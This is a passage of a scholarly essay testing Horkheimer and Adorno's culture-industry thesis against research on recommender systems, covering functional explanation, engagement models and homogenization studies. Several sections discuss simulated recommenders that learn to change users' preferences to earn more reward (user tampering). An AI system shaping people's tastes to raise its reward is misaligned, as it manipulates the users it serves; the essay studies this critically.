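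They also found that a user to whom Netflix recommends a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user to whom it does not. Of this difference, 51.3 percent would exist without the recommendation, because Netflix picks people already inclined to watch. Another 41.9 percent arises because those people respond more strongly than average to a recommendation, and only 6.8 percent is the effect that a recommendation would have on anybody. These results count against the idea that a company can plug any title to any audience, although recommending a title to an average user does roughly triple her small chance of watching it.

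Netflix itself partly shaped the viewing history from which Zielnicki and colleagues infer preferences. If Netflix spent 2024 teaching a viewer to like dating shows, the estimates would treat that taste as an existing preference in 2025. They separate the effect of today's recommendation from the taste she has today, but they don't identify where that taste came from. Zielnicki and colleagues also did not estimate how much Netflix could gain by changing its viewers' tastes, so they have a figure for only one side of the comparison. They make no precise claim about how much recommendations benefit users.

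The objection to Russell is still reasonable as a claim about what a recommender will learn first. It has less force against shifts in preference that nobody rewards. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, even random recommendations changed what readers liked. Field experiments on real feeds are a better guide to such shifts than any estimate of what a company gains.

### Regret without a change of taste

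Many people regret the time they spend on social media. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains this regret without assuming that a platform has changed what they want. For example, when a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, the host takes this as a sign of pleasure and refills the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would move it.

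In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and they treat the considered self's preferences as her real ones. After each item in a feed, her considered self wants to go on with probability $q$. While it does, she gains $\bar v$ per item on average. Every item also costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Each item has a probability $p$ of triggering an impulse to see the next one, whether or not her considered self has had enough. If she uses the platform at all, her expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

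$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that she wants, and the second covers the part in which she can't stop. Suppose that $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. With no impulses she sees five items and gains 5. If the platform finds more compulsive material and $p$ rises to 0.8, she sees nine items and gains 1. At $p = 5/6$ she sees ten items and gains nothing. The platform's engagement figures keep rising up to that point, but if $p$ rises any further she stops visiting.

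Now suppose the platform instead makes its content interesting for longer, so that $q$ is 0.9 and $p$ is zero. She again sees ten items, but this time she gains 10. The platform cannot tell the two cases apart from session length alone, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that it could confuse them even if it cared only about its users' happiness. They suggest surveying users or inserting breaks into the feed. If many people leave as soon as a break comes, impulse was probably keeping them there.

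In this model, what audiences want comes first, but engagement is a poor guide to it. Regret is also weak evidence of a manufactured preference, because a user who regrets a wasted evening must still have her considered preference. If the platform had changed that preference too, she would be content. Adorno's customers, who half see through the industry's products and want them anyway, fit this model quite well, and it doesn't require that anyone manufactured their considered wants.

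Kleinberg and colleagues fix $p$ and $q$ for a given supply of content, however long someone has used the platform. They note that in formal models of addiction, by contrast, past consumption changes later utility. Horkheimer and Adorno thought that films trained people to react automatically, and a feed might similarly strengthen the impulse to scroll. In that case $p$ would rise with use, and the platform would have manufactured the impulse while leaving the considered preference unchanged. Testing this would require following users from their first weeks on a platform, because regret reported years later can't show whether the impulse grew with use.

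### Users who stop clicking

People who notice that a feed is changing them can also use it less. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, a lone user who does so drifts back to her original opinion. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, extend that model to a user who has friends. Her opinion is a number between −1 and 1. Let $x_0$ be her original opinion, $n$ the average opinion of the people she listens to, and $u$ the position of the items that the platform recommends. Her next opinion is

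$$\alpha x_0 + \beta n + (1-\alpha-\beta)u \quad \text{if she clicks,} \qquad \frac{\alpha x_0 + \beta n}{\alpha+\beta} \quad \text{if she does not}$$

Whenever the user's opinion has moved more than a set distance from $x_0$, she cuts her probability of clicking by a fixed factor. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would move her opinion past that distance, her probability of clicking eventually falls to zero.

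A user who protects herself this way gives up whatever she enjoyed on the platform. In the model, the policy is worth it only if she cares enough about keeping her opinions as they were. She must also remember those opinions and keep treating them as the standard. The music listener would not be alarmed in June, because by then she likes the tracks. The model therefore describes how people can resist a change they notice and dislike, but they would neither notice nor dislike a successful manufactured preference.

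Recommendations can still influence a user through her friends after she stops clicking. Suppose everyone's opinion starts at 0, the platform always recommends items at 1, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.3. If everyone keeps clicking, opinions settle at about 0.43. If one user stops clicking but keeps listening to friends who still click, her opinion settles at about 0.18. Hayek expected the example of other people to offset the pressure of a single producer. In this case, her friends are under the same pressure, and their example is the only reason her opinion doesn't return to 0.

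## Did the older thesis explain how preferences are shaped?

Even if Horkheimer and Adorno were right that people came to want what the studios and radio networks supplied, and that the companies profited, this wouldn't explain why the companies supplied it. A studio might have made formulaic films because they were cheap, and their convenient effect on audiences might have been luck. For there to be a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need", the need that the supply produces must in turn sustain the supply.

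In the late 1970s and the 1980s, the Marxist theorists Jon Elster and G. A. Cohen argued about explanations of this kind. Neither was writing about films or radio, but their standards can be used to check whether the culture industry thesis explains how preferences are shaped.

### What a functional explanation needs

A functional explanation accounts for something by its effects, such as its benefit to some group. People can easily mistake an ordinary claim about effects for a functional explanation. In *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of seminar questions with comments by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, a student mentions the finding that children who eat breakfast do better at school. Wright points out that this is only a claim about what breakfast does. A functional explanation of why children eat breakfast would also have to show how good marks lead them to keep eating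 it.

Elster thought that Marxists usually left out this return path. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), he gives five conditions that must hold before a benefit Y to a group Z can explain a practice X:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who carry on X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. Y maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

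The third and fourth conditions, which are easier to meet than the fifth, exclude cases in which somebody planned the result. If a publisher plugs a song because he expects people to start wanting it, his expectation explains the plugging, and no functional explanation is needed.

Elster returned to the subject in an essay in *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer, 1986), where he describes two ways an explanation can go wrong without a loop. One is that a third factor may cause both the practice and its benefit. He adapts an example from the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that subjects in the ancient world accepted their submission because people tend to reconcile themselves to what they cannot change. Their resignation appeared under severe inequality, which was exactly where it was useful to the rulers. But severe inequality produced both the resignation and its usefulness, so the usefulness does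 not explain the resignation.

The other is that a real mechanism may never operate. If rulers stood ready to manipulate anyone who doubted them, but their subjects had already resigned themselves, the rulers would have nothing to do. Their readiness to manipulate would not explain the resignation either.

Cohen replied that we can have good reason to accept a functional explanation before we know the mechanism. In a chapter that Roemer reprints, he imagines that factories grow in just those industries where larger factories would cut costs, and not in others. It is then plausible that they grow because growth saves money. We might not know whether managers planned this or whether competition eliminated the small workshops. The general law behind such an explanation has the form

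$$(A \Rightarrow B) \Rightarrow A$$

where $A$ is growth and $B$ is lower costs: whenever growth would lower costs, growth occurs. The arrows have to stand for causal tendencies, because in ordinary propositional logic the whole formula is equivalent to $A$. Nothing here works backwards in time. The industry already has the property that growth would cut its costs, and this property explains the growth.

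Cohen requires evidence for the claim that something exists because it is needed. He describes ten communities that will fall apart unless they acquire a religion. A prophet visits all ten, but only one converts, and the other nine perish. The surviving community did need a religion, but it converted because its members liked the prophet's looks, not because of that need.

Elster concedes that Cohen's argument is hard to fault in principle. His remaining objections are practical. There are often too few cases to support a general law, and it is usually better to look for the mechanism than to collect more cases. He also accepts that an explanation can improve by degrees. In his example, upward mobility brings able people into the ruling class, which makes a regime prosperous. Prosperity creates more openings and changes people's preferences, so that they want to rise instead of rebelling,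 and mobility continues. Someone who knows only that mobility brings prosperity has a poor explanation. Each further link improves it, and once every link is in place, it is an ordinary causal explanation.

Horkheimer and Adorno do badly by Cohen's standard. To meet it, they would have to find places where formulaic entertainment would not have created demand for itself, and show that companies there did not supply it. Germany's subsidised theatres and orchestras come closest, but Horkheimer and Adorno never compared German tastes with American ones. This leaves them with roughly one case, the American system of the 1940s, so their explanation depends on finding a feedback loop.

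### Looking for the loop in the culture industry

The talent scouts are part of a loop, but it explains how singers are shaped rather than how listeners' preferences are. Presumably a young singer learns from the radio how a singer should sound, a scout picks her because she sounds that way, and the next young singer learns from her. This would work just as well if listeners' tastes never changed, as long as people kept listening.

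The executives narrow the supply of films by rejecting whatever departs from their own rules or their idea of the consumer, and this may narrow tastes too. But those tastes could sustain the narrow supply only if the executives revised their idea of the consumer as real consumers changed, and Horkheimer and Adorno don't describe how that would happen. If the executives never revise it, the films are explained by their stubbornness rather than by consumers' tastes.

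Audience research is meant to carry information back to the company, but the charts Horkheimer and Adorno describe group people by income. Films don't change anyone's income, so the charts would look the same even if the studios had spent twenty years manufacturing tastes. A chart of what each group enjoyed would change with those tastes, but Horkheimer and Adorno don't describe one.

Studios planned by ticket sales, so changes in audiences' tastes affected which films they made. If a run of formulaic films gave people a taste for formula, such films would sell more tickets and producers would make more of them. Nobody would have to plan this, or even notice that tastes had changed.

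Studios would respond to ticket sales in the same way even if tastes stayed fixed. If audiences had always wanted happy endings, ticket sales would have reflected this and studios would have made films that had them. Ticket sales therefore explain only the half of the circle in which wants shape supply. The other half, in which supply shapes wants, rests on Horkheimer and Adorno's account of how films train their viewers and on Adorno's account of plugging.

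Horkheimer and Adorno's own remarks about work also raise Veyne's problem. If tiring jobs make workers want easy films, the same tiredness makes those films useful to employers, who need workers to recover before the next shift. The films could be as useful as Horkheimer and Adorno suppose even if they did not manufacture the demand.

Horkheimer and Adorno describe another circle, in advertising, that does not depend on any change in taste. Only companies that can pay the radio networks' rates can reach the public, and the money flows back to the same large combines. This could explain why a few companies stayed in control, whatever their listeners liked.

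### Who benefits, and who does the selecting

Sometimes the benefit goes to nobody who could act on it. According to Adorno and Horkheimer, a company that cannot fully exploit its contract with a declining star makes a loss, but this is "a legitimate expense for the system as a whole". That doesn't explain why the company would accept the loss. Elster makes the same complaint about explanations that appeal to the needs of capital, which has no "eyes that see and hands that move". He also objects that Marxists switch the beneficiary between the ruling class and society in general, and stop tracing consequences wherever it suits them. If a studio's profit shows that the system works and its loss is an expense of the system, neither result can count against the thesis.

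Horkheimer and Adorno say that the power of society forces the mechanism on the industry, and that commercial agencies only give "an artificial impression of being in command". This rules out a conspiracy of managers, which would solve the problem because each could agree to take losses for the others. They therefore need a process that works without anyone directing it.

Market competition could be such a process, and here Horkheimer and Adorno have a stronger case. Elster accepts that competition can resemble natural selection, with profitable firms surviving and others failing. Wright notes in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* that a firm's features can help it survive even if nobody chose them for the sake of profit. Horkheimer and Adorno's "economic mechanism of selection" sounds similar, and they write of outsiders driven into bankruptcy or into a syndicate. If one studio's formulaic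 films happened to create a taste for more of the same, while another's varied films created no such taste, the first studio would grow and the second would close. The effect on audiences would then explain why formula survived.

This is the best mechanism available in Horkheimer and Adorno's materials, but it has two gaps. First, the second studio would also have closed if audiences had preferred formula from the start. Second, selection needs competitors, while they describe an industry that a few companies already dominate. Elster also doubts that this sort of adaptation can usually keep up with changing social conditions.

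Horkheimer and Adorno also make the larger claim that mass culture helps an unjust society survive. In *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, Rosen examines the kind of theory behind this claim, starting from Adorno's definition of ideology as "necessary false consciousness". He takes "necessary" to mean that false beliefs and values sustain a social order and exist because they sustain it. He sees no good evidence that societies generally produce the consciousness needed to sustain them, and in his view Marxists have no theory comparable to natural selection that would explain how societies could do so.

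Rosen also notes that people can comply without accepting anything. Hostages may know that together they could overpower a lone gunman, yet be unable to coordinate. Similarly, a listener who is sick of the hit parade cannot change a network's schedule by herself. She may leave the radio on because nothing else is available, and we could then infer little about what she wants from her listening.

Finlayson (2014), in *On Mountains and Molehills*, replies that Rosen mistakes the theory's purpose, which was never mainly to explain why oppressed people fail to rebel. She also doubts that reasoning about perfectly rational agents reveals much about real ones. Both points seem fair. But her working definition of ideological false consciousness still requires a functional explanation, in terms of the social interests that the distortion serves, so her reply doesn't remove the need for a loop. Rosen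 names *Dialectic of Enlightenment* among the works he finds most fruitful, because Horkheimer and Adorno explore modern forms of consciousness as something distinctive, but that strength doesn't supply the missing mechanism.

### How reward closes the loop in a recommender

Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, names two main ways in which the consequences of a behaviour can explain why it recurs. One is reinforcement, as when infants cry more because their parents pick them up when they cry. The other is selection, as when animals that forage well leave more offspring. He was writing about living things, but the simulated recommenders use both. Evans and Kasirzadeh's learner works by reinforcement, repeating whatever has led to clicks. Krueger and colleagues use a very pure form of selection, population-based training, which replaces the worst learners with copies of the best.

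REINFORCE, the training method from Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma test, shows the return path in one line. Let $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a learner with settings $w$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each choice, the method changes the settings by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, G_t\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The last factor is the direction of adjustment that makes the chosen action more likely. Actions followed by more reward are therefore reinforced more strongly. For a long-horizon learner, $G_t$ includes clicks that happen after the user has changed.

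The earlier example of the three evenings shows that a change in the user can explain the learner's behaviour. Suppose the service decides once, with probability $p$, to play the slow electronic track on all three evenings, and otherwise plays the familiar song. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected discounted number of finished tracks is about $1.63 + 0.14p$, so training raises $p$. If hearing the track had no effect on the listener, her chance of finishing it would stay at 0.4. The total would then be about $1.63 - 0.54p$, and training would lower $p$. The service therefore learns to play the track because hearing it makes her more likely to finish it on later evenings.

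Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition of exploiting user tampering makes the same comparison, which also addresses Elster's two worries. If a third factor or a rival mechanism fully explained the recommendations, they would stay the same when the effect on the user was removed. Nobody could make this comparison for Hollywood, because it would require rerunning the industry with audiences whose tastes were unaffected by films.

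A recommender fits most of Elster's five conditions. The third is harder to meet, because the company does intend to raise engagement. But it need not intend to do so by changing people's tastes, and it may not recognise that those changes produce the extra engagement. The feedback loop passes through the company's reward signal, and no employee has to understand it.

Neither reinforcement nor selection produces every beneficial behaviour. Elster explains that natural selection cannot reach a better form by way of a harmful one, because an organism with the harmful form leaves no descendants to complete the change. In reinforcement experiments, laboratory animals choose between a lever that rewards them by the number of presses and one that rewards them after varying intervals. They press the second far more often than would maximise their total reward.

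In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, the recommender took a short-term loss by showing partisan users a run of articles they were unlikely to click on. An ordinary myopic learner has no incentive to take that loss, although selection between learners can sometimes create one. The machine-learning account therefore gives a condition under which this loop should be absent, while Horkheimer and Adorno give no condition as definite.

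| Step | Film studio and box office | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something chooses the supply | Executives follow past hits and best-sellers | The policy picks an item for one user |
| The supply changes what people want | Horkheimer and Adorno argue for this without measuring it | Researchers write this into the simulation |
| The changed want leaves a record | Ticket sales | Later clicks or completed plays, counted as reward |
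| The record changes the supply | Producers copy what sold | Training makes the rewarded choices more likely |
| If supply had no effect on wants | Studios might still copy hits | A policy that exploits tampering would be different |

The recommender account is stronger in the last two rows. In the second row, the two accounts are about equally weak. Even if supply responded perfectly to what people want, it would manufacture no preferences unless exposure also changed what they want.

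### Owner or objective

The two accounts also differ about causes. Adorno and Horkheimer attribute the sameness of mass culture to technology's "function in today's economy", not to any law of technology as such, and they trace that function to the power of those with the strongest economic hold over society. Adorno later spoke of a "technological veil" that leads people to blame machines for constraints that come from social conditions. The simulations contain a learner and an objective but no owner, profit or economy, so the learner would behave the same way if a charity ran it.

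Horkheimer and Adorno support their view by comparing the telephone with the radio. Telephone subscribers could speak as well as listen, while radio made everyone a listener with no means of replying. But the telephone and radio differed as technologies as well as in how they were organised. Comparing American networks, which sold advertising, with the BBC, which relied on a licence fee, would have been more informative because both used radio to broadcast to a mass audience, although British and American listeners also differed in other ways.

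Owners can still influence preferences by choosing the recommender's training objective, and a company that sells advertising has an obvious reason to choose engagement. The absence of owners from the simulations therefore does not refute Horkheimer and Adorno. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of commercial services but only 30 percent of public ones train for engagement, and that training for engagement changes the tastes of 20 percent of users, while training for anything else changes the tastes of 5 percent. Commercial services would then change the tastes of 17 percent of their users on average, and public ones 9.5 percent. Ownership would matter a good deal, even though a public service that trained for engagement would change the tastes of the same share of users as a commercial one that did.

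A service may choose engagement for reasons other than profit. A public broadcaster can measure it as easily as a commercial service can, and may need large audiences to justify its funding. To separate the effect of ownership from that of the objective, a commercial service and a public one could each run the same learner on the same catalogue, randomly assigning comparable listeners to two groups. The learner would be rewarded for engagement in one group and for a public-service goal in the other. If tastes shifted equally under both owners whenever the reward was engagement, the objective would be the immediate cause. Researchers would still need to find out how far ownership determines which objective a service adopts.

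A public-service goal might not remove the loop. If a broadcaster rewarded its recommender when people listened to a wider range of music six months later, the recommender could score better by giving people a taste for unfamiliar music. If it did so for that reason, it would be exploiting user tampering by Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition. Hayek might approve, since he thought it worthwhile to teach children to enjoy poetry. The mechanism needs a reward that depends on what people do later, but that reward need not be commercial. Who owns the recommender may still affect which tastes it is rewarded for encouraging.

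### Claims that Adorno foresaw algorithmic media

Some business ethicists argue that Adorno anticipated the general direction of today's algorithmic media with striking accuracy, though they concede that he could not have foreseen particular inventions. Streaming services play the next episode automatically, which removes the moment when a viewer might decide to stop. The "like" button, they argue, teaches people to judge what they read by whether it pleases them. They regard the button as the profit motive in technological form, and they find Adorno's theory credible because it explains many such developments together.

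These examples illustrate his complaints about distraction and unthinking reactions well, but they are weaker evidence of manufactured preferences. Automatic play can keep someone watching without changing what she wants on reflection, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive self. The argument about the "like" button is more relevant because it concerns how people judge, but it needs evidence that the button changed their judgement. Calling the button a product of the profit motive also assumes an answer to the question about owners and objectives. And a theory broad enough to explain work, leisure and politics together may fit new developments easily because it rules out so few of them.

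A feed also varies from user to user, whereas a network sent everyone the same programme. Even if personalisation turns out not to matter, defenders of the thesis have mostly matched Adorno's descriptions to later products. Elster would ask them to explain how a changed preference brings about more of what changed it.

The machine-learning researchers identified that path through work on other problems, including the statistics of changing data, reward tampering and an old puzzle about economic forecasts, none of which belongs to critical theory. Adorno may still have anticipated their findings, since he could have done so without influencing them. But their success in specifying a loop is not evidence that he had specified one.

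## Uniform products and personalised feeds

The most common reason for rejecting the comparison with recommenders is that Horkheimer and Adorno wrote about broadcasting. Everyone who tuned in to a network in 1944 heard the same programme at the same time, and they describe the broadcasts as "all exactly the same". A music service today can send two people in one household feeds with no songs in common. If one of them skips a track, the service can change what that person hears next, whereas a radio listener who switched off had no effect on the schedule.

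Users now also make much of the content. Adorno and Horkheimer complained that radio confined private broadcasters to an amateur field organised from above. Today a teenager can record a song in her bedroom and upload it without a talent scout's approval. Hollywood had no sales figures for the unusual films it never made, but a music service can count how often people play unusual songs. Low play counts may mean that few people want them.

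### The reply from the 1944 chapter

In Horkheimer and Adorno's account, companies already divide consumers into types on colour-coded charts and supply each type with its own grade of much the same product, "so that none may escape". On this view, a personalised feed continues the practice, with each person treated as a separate type.

Expósito Reyes (2023), in *Dialéctica de la Ilustración en tiempo de la razón algorítmica*, applies this reply to Spotify. The company sorts music into more than 6,000 genres and keeps a "taste profile" of each listener, which includes how widely she explores and how much mainstream music she plays. Every Monday its Discover Weekly playlist offers her thirty songs that fit the profile and she has not yet played there. All the large services have more music than anyone could hear in a lifetime, so Expósito Reyes argues that they really sell the appearance of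 individuality, much as Adorno said of pseudo-individualisation. He thinks the profile sets a listener apart only to make her like everyone else in the long run, and he worries that she will come to resemble her profile.

In his account, Discover Weekly's software looks for playlists containing music the listener already enjoys, and gives more weight to those with many followers and those that Spotify compiled. This could make listeners more alike, because two quite different listeners could get songs from the same popular playlists. But the software then drops songs that don't fit each listener's profile, which should push the two apart again. A description of the software isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

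### Measuring sameness

Each person's listening can become more varied while different people's listening becomes more alike. Suppose three listeners each play 12 tracks a month. In January, each splits her plays equally between two artists the others never play. Their streaming service then recommends the same three popular artists to all of them. By June, each has dropped one of her original artists and splits her plays equally among the one she kept and the three recommended artists.

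| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Artists each listener plays | 2 | 4 |
| Overlap between any two listeners | 0% | 60% |
| Concentration of all plays | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Artists that anybody plays | 6 | 6 |

The overlap between listeners $u$ and $v$ is

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|I_u \cap I_v|}{|I_u \cup I_v|}$$

where $I_u$ is the set of artists that $u$ plays. In June any two listeners share three artists out of the five they play between them. Concentration is the measure from the Netflix estimates, applied here to artists. It equals the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same artist.

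The service had broadened each listener's range and also made the three of them more alike. Both findings come from counting artists, which can't show whether the music itself had become more uniform. All six artists might be recording essentially the same thirty-two-bar song, and that kind of uniformity was Adorno's main complaint.

### Whether recommendations make people more alike

Fleder, Hosanagar and Buja (2009), in *Recommender Systems and their Effects on Consumers*, found that real listeners' music overlapped more after they began receiving recommendations. They studied a free iTunes add-on that suggested six artists similar to the one playing. On installation, it also retrieved the history of the user's music library, so they could see what she had added before she received any recommendations. They compared 1,794 people who installed it in March 2007 with 858 who installed it from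 May onwards and so received no recommendations during the study. In the first group, the share of pairs of users who had added songs by at least one artist in common rose from 23 percent in January and February to 46 percent in March and April. In the second group, it stayed at 19 percent.

Most of this increase arose because the first group added about 50 percent more songs than before, and people who add more songs are more likely to overlap by chance. When Fleder and colleagues used random samples to hold the number of songs equal, the share rose only from 23 to 27 percent. A more similar mix of artists therefore accounts for about 4 points of the 23-point increase. Even this could partly reflect who installed the add-on and when, since people were not assigned to it at random. The analysis also leaves out the roughly half of March installers who removed the add-on before the study ended.

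*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) compares pairs of listeners around the time they adopted Spotify. The pairs became more alike because they were hearing more music. Once this increase is accounted for, they became less alike, and the effect grew over time. Spotify also gave these listeners a huge catalogue and a search box, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of its recommendations.

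*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) reports a randomised experiment with podcast recommendations on Spotify. All the users received recommendations, but only one group's were personalised. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9 percent. It made the average person's podcasts 11.5 percent less varied, while variety across all users rose by 6 percent. This is the reverse of the invented example, because each person's range narrowed while people's listening became less alike.

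These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare recommendations with different things. Fleder and colleagues compared people who received recommendations with people who found music without the add-on, and found that recommendations made users slightly more alike. Holtz and Aral compared personalised recommendations with unpersonalised ones, and personalisation will almost certainly make people less alike if the alternative is to suggest much the same items to everybody. Comparing a feed with a radio network is the second kind of comparison. Horkheimer and Adorno would want to compare the feed with what people would have listened to if no company had chosen for them, which none of these studies observed.

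The most recent large experiment is evidence against growing uniformity. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the original recommender, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the period. The improvements reduced the concentration of recommendations by 5.7 percent and of plays by 1.2 percent, and people played 1.2 percent more distinct titles. All the researchers worked for Netflix. Because they compared one personalised system with a slightly better one, the experiment shows how the improvements changed viewing, but not how alike Netflix has made its viewers overall.

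### Whether each person's range narrows

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, give more reason to think that recommendations narrow a person's range. They examined about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million paying subscribers in July 2019. They represented each song as a point, with songs that often appear on the same playlists close together, and scored each listener by how widely her songs were scattered. On this measure, two Beatles songs are less varied than a funk song and a Gregorian chant, whereas a simple count would treat both pairs as equally varied.

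Music that people chose for themselves was typically much more varied than music from algorithmic or curated playlists and radio. People whose listening became more varied over time also tended to move away from those sources. These associations don't establish that the sources narrow listening, since someone may put on an automatic playlist because she wants two hours of the same mood. Spotify also has a commercial reason to worry about narrowing. Among people who played the same number of songs, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave, although variety may not be why they stayed.

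The measure is based on how listeners group songs, so it could miss the uniformity of form that Adorno described. A country ballad and a dance track may rarely appear on the same playlist and still have the same form.

Few experiments last long enough to show the effects of years of retraining, so researchers also use simulations. In 2018 Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt reported that training recommenders on data shaped by earlier recommendations made simulated users more alike and served them less well. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) distinguishes the variety in what each user consumes from the differences between users, which earlier work had treated as a trade-off. In its simulations, standard recommenders mainly affect the differences between users.

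*The Diversity Paradox revisited* examines the apparent paradox that recommenders broaden what each person consumes while concentrating overall consumption on fewer items. Its simulations start from the real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of Last.fm, a music site. Each simulated user follows the recommender with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently. The study tests eight recommenders and retrains them on the new data over two simulated years.

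At the end, users who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm. On Amazon, purchases also became more concentrated. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few take nearly all the sales. With one algorithm, it rose from 0.71 with no recommendations to 0.95 when users always followed them. Overlap between Amazon users' purchases more than doubled with three of the algorithms. On Last.fm, where users' listening overlapped less to begin with, overlap rose by at most 15 percent, and fell slightly with one algorithm.

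When the researchers followed simulated users over time, each user's consumption became steadily less varied, however likely the user was to follow recommendations. They conclude that the feedback loop reduces individual variety and that the apparent broadening is an illusion. But the probabilities they tested ranged from one to zero, and a recommender can hardly narrow the choices of someone who never follows it. The users may be narrowing their own choices, since two fifths of the options they consider when choosing alone are the items they have already consumed most.

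The measure of individual variety also ignores how many items a user has tried. It records only how evenly she spreads her consumption over them. The three listeners in the invented example divide their plays equally in both months, so they score the same with two artists as with four. The researchers recognise a similar problem in their own results. With one algorithm, Last.fm users scored as more varied because they shifted their plays among artists they already knew rather than exploring new ones.

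### Creators who work for the metric

Anyone can upload a song, but it still has to reach listeners. Aridor and colleagues explain that recommenders tend to fall back on popular titles when they have too little data about the others. Better technology reduces this tendency only where there is enough data. In the Netflix experiment, moderately popular titles gained at the expense of the top 5 percent, while the less popular half of the catalogue gained hardly anything.

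An odd song's low play count is weak evidence that nobody wants it, since the service may have shown it to almost no one. But a determined listener can still find the song because it exists, unlike the films Hollywood never made.

Creators who know how a recommender ranks their work can also adapt before they make anything. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe creators moving towards formats and topics that have drawn high engagement, such as sensational or emotionally charged ones. Creators can do this by looking at their own figures, without instructions from an executive. They resemble Horkheimer and Adorno's performers, who adapted to the culture industry long before it put them on show.

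*After One-Click Video* (2026) models a platform that tests each new video on a small trial audience before promoting it. A producer who wants only traffic can concentrate on the cover and the first three seconds, which decide the trial. As more producers do this, a strong opening reveals less about the rest of the video. In the model, if new content grows threefold and all the added videos are just good enough to pass the trial, good videos make up only about 7 percent of the top pool. This kind of production predates current recommenders. By 2009 one company was already publishing more than four thousand articles and videos a day and paying freelancers 15 to 20 dollars for each.

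A quality threshold can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) analyses a case in which the platform recommends only content above a set standard. Able creators then make just enough effort to reach it, and less able ones give up. In another case, the platform shows viewers some content from categories they don't prefer. These viewers enjoy it less, but the larger audience encourages creators in those categories to work harder, which benefits the people who do like those categories. A personalised feed may therefore include items chosen for their effect on creators.

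Horkheimer and Adorno thought that the culture industry had let effects and technical detail take precedence over the work as a whole. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Jagadeesan, Immorlica and Lucier, 2024) suggests a less simple relation between effect and quality. In its model, creators compete for recommendations and can invest both in quality and in tricks that raise engagement. Creators who use more tricks also produce higher quality, and making tricks harder to produce can even lower quality. A likely reason is that people tolerate clickbait only if the content is good enough, so more tricks require more quality. Even so, ranking by engagement in the model can leave users worse off than random recommendations.

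These models all concern incentives and don't show that songs or films have become more alike. Research that Aridor and colleagues cite points to a large increase in the number of new products since distribution went digital, and to continued production of medium-budget films. That counts against the idea that fewer products are being made, though a larger number of films could still follow the same formula.

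### Which claim about sameness survives

A recommender could manufacture preferences without making people's tastes more alike. It might lead one listener to want slow electronic music and her neighbour to want sea shanties, so that their tastes differ more than before. Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated recommender pushed left-wing and right-wing users in opposite directions. Personalisation therefore doesn't refute the claim that the system produces the wants it serves. Growing overlap wouldn't prove that claim either, since the three listeners in the invented example may have discovered artists they were always going to like.

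The phrase "all exactly the same" does not describe what people receive in personalised feeds. The evidence also doesn't support a general claim that recommenders make people's consumption converge, because whether it converges or diverges depends on the algorithm and on what it is compared with. A claim about production is more plausible, namely that work made for the same metric becomes alike in the features the metric rewards, even when its subjects differ. For example, a gardening video and a boxing video could reach entirely separate audiences and still open with the same kind of three-second teaser.

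This claim can be tested, unlike the assertion that all differences between products are illusory. YouTube's switch from clicks to viewing time in 2012 changed creators' incentives in the same way for every subject. If the claim is right, videos about gardening and boxing should have changed in similar ways afterwards, with the largest changes on channels that depended heavily on recommendations. If they did not, that would be evidence against even this narrower version of the sameness claim.

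## Experiments on whether exposure creates liking

Plugging can turn a song into a favourite only if people come to want what they are repeatedly given, and a recommender can gain by changing its users' preferences only under the same condition. Adorno inferred this effect from the experience of hearing a song repeatedly, and Krueger and colleagues built it into their simulated readers. Other researchers have tested it on real people, though they have not all measured the same thing. Some measures record what listeners choose or how they rate it, and neither always matches what they like. A listener might download a song because it tops a chart, find it dull, and still give it four stars because everybody else did. Experimenters can't observe liking directly, so they ask for ratings. A rating is better evidence of liking when nothing in the experiment except the music gives the listener a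 reason to rate a song high or low.

### Plugging in the 1940s

MacDougald (1941), in *The Popular Music Industry*, followed a typical American hit from composition to sheet music sales. He thanked Adorno for continual help with the theory. By his estimate, publishers auditioned 50,000 songs a year and promoted 350 to 400 of them heavily on the radio. No more than 20 sold 100,000 copies. In one tally for 1938, fewer than 2 percent of the songs accounted for 47 percent of all performances.

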